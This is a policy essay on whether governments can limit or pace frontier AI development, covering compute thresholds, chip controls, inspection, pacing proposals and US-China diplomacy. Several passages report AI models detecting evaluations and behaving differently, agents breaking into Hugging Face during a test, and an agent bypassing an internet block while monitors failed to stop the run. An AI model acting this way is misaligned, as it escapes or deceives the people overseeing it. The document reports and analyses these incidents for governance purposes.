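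Training compute is harder to see from outside, because the same data centre can train a model or serve customers. Companies know how much compute each model took but do not publish it, which Ritchie (2026) complains about in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. A regulator could require them to report it and check the figures against their chips and electricity use. Company accounts show spending but do not necessarily separate training from other spending.

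Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest to observe because a new method may exist only in a company's code and its researchers' heads. Barnett suggests that governments could track leading researchers and interview them about their work. This would help less once AI does much of the research.

Regulators can test capability only if they have access to the models, including unreleased ones. Even then, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor report in METR's *Notes* that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests.

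Current laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, but they don't cap it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model does not pose such risks.

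California's SB 53 applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

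As training runs grow, more models cross these thresholds, but rising efficiency lets developers build equally capable models that stay below them. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it. In California, officials can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it.

A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without further training. The capacity to do this is growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6.

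## Which conditions for success does AI meet?

Governments have more control over the supply of AI chips than they had over most of the technologies in the earlier cases, but the leading companies and countries fear falling behind one another. The table applies the eight conditions to a limit on how capable the most advanced AI systems can be. Milder rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would need fewer of the conditions.

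| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers, or a chokepoint | Met, for now | A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips |
| A quantity outsiders can observe | Partly met | Large data centres are visible, but research ideas are not |
| A substitute, or a way to comply that keeps the benefit | Partly met | People could keep today's models, but narrower AI cannot do everything a more capable general model could |
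| Visible harm with a clear cause | Partly met | AI agents have caused security incidents, but the harms people fear most have not happened |
| Modest cost beside the harm | Not met | The cost would be large, and people disagree about the size of the harm |
| Leading producers who do not lose to rivals | Not met | American leaders expect China to gain from any American restraint |
| Penalties for outsiders | Partly met | The United States can withhold chips, but no agreement links this to a limit |
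| Rules that can tighten | Partly met | Officials can lower a compute threshold but cannot undo a discovery |

### A chokepoint in chips

The factories that make advanced AI chips rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and extreme ultraviolet machines. A rival supply chain would probably take a long time to build, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Barnett points out. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

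Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones, which may leave no formal records. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The SemiAnalysis estimate implied that at least 750,000 restricted chips had reached China. If so, they would be enough for seven training runs of 100,000 chips each, provided their owners could bring them together.

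Owners may not need to bring their chips together, because distributed training splits one run among many smaller data centres. Buyers in the 1990s similarly linked ordinary computers to get round export limits. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled adversary might disguise the transfers. Researchers at large companies and in small groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

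The chokepoint also controls training much better than use, because a finished model can run on a few chips. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive.

### What could inspectors check?

Inspectors could count chips in three steps, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They would obtain production and sales records from the main chipmakers, compare the total with the chips that known projects declare, and search satellite images and electricity data for hidden data centres.

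Research is much harder to check, and hidden research could eventually make up for a shortage of chips. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading country pauses completely, while a hidden project with a fraction *s* of its compute keeps improving its methods. If the compute needed halves every *D* months, the hidden project catches up after

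$$t = D\log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

months. In years, this gives:

| Hidden project's compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 1% of the leader's | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

A hidden project would probably improve more slowly than this, because it would have fewer chips for experiments and could not draw on open research elsewhere. But it could speed up if AI did the research itself.

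Sceptics of verification argue that neither the US nor China would accept monitoring that exposed its secrets, and that monitoring that protects them is not ready. A government might feed the monitoring system false information about what its chips are doing, or tamper with the chips using lasers. AI Frontiers instead proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies in each other's countries, with read-only access to code, messages and records of computing jobs. They could look for unapproved training runs and for AI systems doing research without supervision.

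Such inspectors would learn a great deal, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, and that governments could steal the rest. This answer is reasonable for companies but weaker for military data centres and state research programmes, where Barnett expects governments to resist inspection. The comparison with nuclear arms inspections is also limited, because inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build better ones, but might learn how to build a better model by reading a rival's code.

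Barnett sees one advantage for inspectors. So few people can advance the frontier of AI that a government might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips, which rivals could easily confirm, but they would lose the use of their existing models.

Nobody can reliably verify that a country has deleted a model. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and a developer could keep one. Treaty inspectors could therefore verify the destruction of a missile more easily than the deletion of a dangerous model.

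### Could narrower AI be a substitute?

Refrigerators could work without CFCs because the harm came from the gas rather than from cooling itself. With AI, the abilities that make a model useful may also make it dangerous, so a substitute would have to provide the usefulness without the danger.

Carlsmith discusses a proposal to stop building systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. A tool might design drugs without being able to run a company or write its own successor. AI Frontiers would similarly allow training for medicine and for software with mathematical proofs of correctness. Carlsmith expects users to lose more than supporters of tool AI hope. A company that wants one system to manage a whole project would get less from a set of specialised tools.

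A limit on new models could let people keep using existing ones, as the rules that Barnett describes would. People would then give up future improvements but not present benefits, which makes such a limit easier to accept than a ban on use, such as China's ban on Bitcoin mining.

Permitted training would be hard to distinguish from forbidden training, because training a model in mathematics or programming might also improve its general reasoning. AI Frontiers suggests measuring how much each round of later training improves a model and blocking rounds that improve it too much. Inspectors would then need a good measure of capability, but the existing ones have serious weaknesses.

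### Incidents and public opinion in 2026

AI caused more visible trouble in 2026 than before. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's August investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the AI workers' petition of 28 July, which called for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, and another put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%.

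Most Americans want slower AI development. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide for general readers, notes that majorities of every party, age group and gender thought AI was developing too fast.

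But people who think AI is moving too fast may disagree about which rules they want. The same guide lists worries about electricity use, jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and concentrated power. Someone who mainly worries about electricity might be satisfied with limits on data centres that did little to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

The harm from AI so far is also much smaller than the harm that a limit on the frontier would aim to prevent. AI Frontiers, which supports a slowdown, describes the risks to date as mild enough for governments and companies to handle as they arise. By contrast, fallout had already made people ill when governments signed the nuclear test ban, so the harm was visible without a forecast.

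### What would a delay cost?

AI companies have a lot of money at stake, since their revenue is growing severalfold each year. Investors have also paid for data centres assuming that models will keep improving. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint and society to become more dependent on AI, both of which would make a limit harder to adopt later.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that regulation need not be so costly. It says environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and credits them with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. American exhaust limits support part of this argument, because cars kept improving under them. But those limits made each car cleaner and were not meant to slow engineering. A rule that left AI progress as fast as before might make AI safer, but it would not change the trend.

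If advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it would harm patients as well as businesses. Carlsmith estimates that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end both risks. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then need to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

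Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, also found that the harms of delaying more than a few years generally outweighed the benefits. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so the calculation mainly shows what supporters of a delay need to demonstrate. Governments also consider losses that the calculation leaves out, such as lost revenue and military power.

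### Rivalry between the United States and China

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back faces a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If both go slowly, the chance is 10%, and otherwise they share power. A country that expects its rival to race should therefore race too.

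Now suppose the country expects its rival to wait. It values leading the world at 1, sharing power at *w* and extinction at 0. Waiting is better if

$$w > \frac{1-p_{\text{race}}}{1-p_{\text{wait}}}$$

where each *p* is the chance of extinction. With Carlsmith's numbers, *w* has to exceed only 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. But a government that put the chances at 5% and 1% would wait only if *w* exceeded 0.96. Whether restraint is rational for a country therefore depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think AI is, and Carlsmith accepts that leaders who doubt the danger may race regardless.

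American leaders have mostly emphasised winning. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same month that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together" because they value AI for global competition.

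Chinese commentators distrust American calls for restraint. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a veteran American diplomat writes that earlier talks on AI turned into exchanges of grievances, but still regards talking as the first step.

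The two governments have talked more since then. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, though the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). These agreements concern how countries use AI and manage its risks, and none limits how capable it can become.

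Abiri argues that racing brings little security because rivals catch up quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. A small gap weakens the case for sacrificing safety to stay ahead, but it also strengthens American fears that a pause would let China take the lead.

Others think the United States could slow down alone. *America First*, a blog post, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, American companies have less to lose from a domestic limit than they fear. The United States has not slowed down long enough to test this claim.

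### Penalties and revisions

The United States could cut off chips to most countries that refused to join a limit. It has less to threaten China with, because it already restricts China's access. Offering China chips might do more to persuade it to join. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal, combines both methods. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

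Barnett thinks that a limit on AI would need credible threats, including military force in extreme cases. He argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to act against other countries. The Montreal Protocol's trade threat was credible for a similar reason, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous than refusing to import its refrigerators.

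Governments would also have to tighten any compute threshold as methods improved, and Carlsmith suggests designing limits that become stricter over time. He also favours letting developers take the next step once they meet safety standards, but says the standards might have to change if unapproved projects were catching up. Countries would then have to evaluate one another's models, and might have to share valuable algorithms to do so.

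The companies that know most about AI would usually gain from looser limits, as computer makers did in the 1990s. Nobody yet has as much to gain from tighter AI limits as chemical companies had from tighter limits on CFCs.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Some of these conditions may get worse with time. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

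| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones | – |
| Compute thresholds | – | Distributed training improves; limits on research fail | Methods become more efficient; new approaches need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate without people |
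| Politics | Companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the main powers fight | – |

These developments can make one another worse. For instance, if more efficient methods let small clusters train dangerous models, each smuggled chip becomes a bigger problem.

Barnett assumes the kind of limit described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine the threshold. This works only if dangerous models need large clusters to train and nobody has trained one yet. Otherwise inspectors would also have to monitor how models are used, on many more and much smaller clusters.

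The assumption that nobody has trained a dangerous model may already be wrong. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so some current models may be close to meeting it.

Barnett also assumes that the United States and China could bring their allies into an agreement, and that governments want strong assurance that others are complying. The analysis matters less for governments that would accept weaker assurance, such as that from lawsuits or company reports.

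The ratings in the table are judgements, and the paper does not estimate how likely each development is or when it will happen. It argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. But a warning without a visible threshold is hard to test and could justify action at almost any date, so it supports cheap precautions, such as tracking chips, better than it supports an expensive halt.

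### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. They commonly acknowledge several differences:

- AI is software, which is easier to copy and harder to monitor than nuclear material.
- It has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons have a narrow military purpose.
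- Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled early nuclear technology.
- It changes faster than international institutions usually respond.
- Governments do not share a view of its risks like the one that formed after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Comparing chips with uranium has limits too. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. If a country releases a model's weights, it spreads the finished technology in a way that has no direct nuclear equivalent, and controls on chips might then have little effect.

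Some researchers in the review are more hopeful. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checking compliance with AI limits might become no harder than checking compliance with nuclear ones, if governments focused on chips and prepared the necessary methods in advance.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The experts in the Global Times make a similar complaint about American proposals to slow AI. The superpowers did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

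Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, despite tight security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.

### Sceptics and the case for building brakes

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged it "unlikely" that regulation would stop AI from producing explosive economic growth, which they defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They expected limits on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They argued that AI could bring such wealth and military advantage that governments would have strong reasons to evade or repeal any limit, and that falling training costs would make limits harder to enforce. They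 wrote this before the incidents and industry appeals of 2026.

Their historical example was England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, workers left anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology leaks, but weaker evidence about whether rivals could agree to slow down together, because England wanted to keep its lead and other countries had no reason to help.

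Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether regulation could hold back growth for several decades, and accepted that it might cause a delay. More recent writers ask about shorter periods. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades, because research is so hard to monitor. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors inside companies might be enough for "many years of delay". These views are compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 judgement about decades, though the more recent writers put more value on a delay of a few years.

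Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues most strongly for "building the brakes", which means giving governments the option to slow AI. Safety research takes time, and if developers could not make the next generation of AI safe in time, a world without brakes would have no way to wait. People can accept this argument without already believing that a pause is necessary.

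Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could do harm. It could concentrate power in a few governments or companies, let authoritarian countries take the lead, provoke a political backlash, or build up an overhang that society is unprepared for when the limit ends. To be certain that nobody was doing secret research, governments would need frightening powers of surveillance. The longer a limit lasted, the more surveillance they would need, because better methods would make it possible to train a dangerous model on fewer and fewer chips.

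## How do proposals to slow AI compare with earlier limits?

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to pace AI, or limit how fast its capability grows without halting it. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into improving AI. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits cap the amount of progress allowed in a given period.

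The table matches each proposal to slow AI with the most similar earlier limit. Neither the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, nor the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, is law.

| Kind of pacing | Nearest earlier limit | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | CFC production quotas | Draft treaty of 2025; AI Futures Project's compute shares; SAFE AI Act |
| Safety gate | Certification of new cars | Amodei's essays; AI Futures Project's risk cap; SAFE AI Act; MONITOR Act |
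| Speed limit | Gene-splicing rules that loosened with experience | Amodei's waiting period; AI Futures Project's ban on using recent models for research; SAFE AI Act |

Leicht expects politicians to try pacing AI soon, and to use blunt methods, such as shutting one or two laboratories, if nobody has prepared better ones. He also separates pacing from safety law. Someone who opposes detailed safety rules might still support pacing, because slower progress gives cyberdefenders and legislators time to react.

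### Limits on inputs

A quota on CFCs worked partly because a tonne of CFC-11 did the same damage whatever year a factory made it. But a given amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. The draft treaty of 2025, which the United States and China would lead, therefore restricts research as well as training runs.

The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that the US government regulate how companies divide their compute. At least 70% might go to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

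The group assumes that published safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. If a company had been using half its compute to improve its models, its effective share would fall to 10%, a fivefold cut. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, as in the earlier model of AI treaties, a fivefold cut would slow progress by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

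But a fixed share does not stop total compute from growing. If the company's total grew 3.3 times a year, as the world's has, its research compute would return to its old level after 16 months. The rule would produce a level shift, a one-time drop in research compute that leaves its growth rate unchanged, and the government would have to keep raising the minimum shares for a larger effect. The AI Futures Project wants officials to adjust the shares as they measure capabilities.

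Leicht thinks companies could get around input limits fairly easily. For example, a company might pay an outside firm to generate training data, so that the work counted as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

A pause is the extreme case, in which companies spend nothing on improving models. The AI Futures Project would enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, but notes that they might stockpile training data beforehand and that engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The stockpiled data and the efficiency gains could both add to an overhang like the one after the nuclear testing pause of 1958.

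*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

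### Safety gates

The US government bars carmakers from selling models that fail its emissions test. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act would similarly require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff used them, and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk.

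A gate slows progress only when developers cannot pass it. Exhaust limits did not stop engineers from making cars more powerful, and an AI company could likewise advance at full speed if its safety work kept up. From Amodei's point of view this is an advantage, because he wants safety to keep pace with capability. A strict gate could also act as a technology-forcing rule, leading companies to invest more in safety research, as the 1970 exhaust limits led carmakers to invest in catalytic converters.

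Testing compliance is the harder problem, because regulators could measure a car's carbon monoxide in grams per mile, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors estimate that chance and that the government cap it at, say, 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in 17 months. The group chose this high a cap because it assumed a 75% chance of AI takeover if development continued at full speed, and did not think the United States could go much lower alone while staying ahead of China.

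Such estimates would be subjective, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a firm it disliked. A minimum compute share is easier to apply equally. In August the AI Futures Project considered a well-run risk cap the best system in principle, but by December it was arguing against using one to pace AI for now.

### Speed limits

None of the fourteen earlier limits capped how much a technology could improve each year. The rules on gene splicing came closest, because officials relaxed them as scientists gained experience, but those rules limited how risky an experiment could be.

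Amodei proposes a waiting period in which a significantly better model could not help to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei does not want to ban AI companies from using models to write code and filter data, as they already do. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help improve future ones.

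A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the effect. If each generation of models takes *T* months to build, and work on the next cannot start until a wait of *w* months is over, the pace falls to

$$\frac{T}{T+w}$$

of what it was. The table shows the result as a percentage of the original pace.

| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
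| 6 months | 93 | 75 | 67 | 40 |
| 3 months | 87 | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 month | 68 | 34 | 25 | 10 |

A wait of a given length slows progress more when AI is improving quickly, which is when supporters of pacing most want to slow it. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much should also expect the rule to slow progress only a little. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because people and older models could start work on the next generation during the wait.

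Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, AI able to fully automate AI research arrived about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrived about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. If they are roughly right, a 90-day wait would provide much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

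The draft SAFE AI Act is more direct, as it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, and note that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

CAISI would need a reliable measure of capability. Most of the bill's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Time horizons would grow about sixfold in that time if they kept doubling every seven months.

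### When is a speed limit the best rule?

*Technology Speed Limits* gives a theoretical argument for this kind of rule. In its model, neither the regulator nor the company knows whether a technology is safe. They can learn more either by waiting or by irreversibly expanding its use. The company is more willing than society to take risks, either because it gains more from success or because other people bear some of the harm.

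Suppose there is a 40% chance that a technology is dangerous, and everyone will learn the truth in a year. At full scale, a safe technology is worth 10 a year to both society and the company. A dangerous one costs society 20 a year but costs the company only 5. Starting now means two years of use, worth 8 on average to the company and −4 to society. Waiting a year and starting only if the technology is safe is worth 6 on average to both. The company would start now, so society would benefit from a rule that made it wait.

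An adaptive speed limit caps scale in each period, based on what the regulator has learned so far. The company pays nothing if it stays below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty if it goes above. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the company itself.

The paper's first theorem is that no rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the company privately learns and however much it likes risk. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot improve on the path it would choose itself. If the company knows more, it might use that knowledge to go slower than the cap, which also helps society. In the example, the company would hold back in the second year only if it thought the chance of danger was above two thirds, whereas society would want it to hold back above one third.

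The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. The regulator could reward companies that go right up to the cap without weakening its worst-case guarantee. But it would later want to withdraw the reward, because society gains when a company with private doubts holds back. If the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, the simple cap is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace.

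A real regulator of AI would fall short of the model's assumptions in several ways:

- The regulator in the model sees the technology's level exactly, as a single number. Existing measures of AI capability are much less reliable.
- The penalty is unlimited, so the company always obeys. A real company might pay a fine or hide its work.
- There is only one company. Real companies have rivals, some of them in countries the regulator does not govern.
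- The regulator knows how much society would gain or lose, and wants only what is best for society. In reality people disagree about the danger of AI, and officials face elections and lobbying.

The theorems also concern the worst case, so a different rule might do better on average. The paper supports letting a cap change as evidence arrives, but a government cannot work out from it how fast to let AI improve.

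### Should companies set their own pace?

Amodei's September proposals had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on pace in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

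Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom Anthropic can dismiss, and who earn far less than the Anthropic staff they work beside, may end up applying for jobs at the company. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

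This objection gained weight in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. After safety advocates responded angrily, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

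Amodei's November essay was firmer. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Outside pressure may have contributed to the change, but the timing alone cannot prove it.

DuPont also had a commercial interest in limits on CFCs, but governments wrote the terms and tightened them well beyond what the company had first accepted. Karpf's objection is therefore a strong argument against letting Anthropic write the rules, but a weaker one against pacing. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take a similar view of self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety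 Legislation* (2026).

### What companies have done so far

The White House has so far preferred self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

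The accord creates no legal duties and does not limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

OpenAI has gone further by stopping some of its own work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios reported that month that the pause covered some reinforcement learning and would last two weeks. At a staff meeting in September, chief executive Sam Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue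 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), but no joint pause followed.

The next pause came after an agent bypassed a block on internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, but ChatGPT and its service for developers kept running (北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026)). The company abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. Work resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

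The incident also showed how a company's own safeguards can fail. 罗 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁"踩刹车"背后* that monitors noticed the agent within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as planned. Staff were unsure whether to halt it, and two and a half hours passed before they did. OpenAI's November report describes a new central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

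Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which makes its promises easier to check but does not slow its research. On 30 November it also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research would continue.

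### Do any AI trends show an effect?

No published measure of AI capability shows a slowdown that these actions could have caused. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February. But most of the data in both cases come from before the pauses, and Anthropic's waiting period is less than a week old, so these measures are a poor test of whether the actions slowed progress.

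OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress at the company had stopped for that time, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would be only 8% shorter than without them. Comparing OpenAI with rivals that did not pause would not help much in measuring the effect, because companies release models at irregular intervals and one model can easily exceed the trend by more than 8%.

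A lasting limit would be easier to detect. If a law halved the growth rate, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold in a year instead of 3.3-fold, and after two years they would be less than a third as long as expected. An evaluator would still have to estimate growth without the law, which is difficult when the trend has recently sped up.
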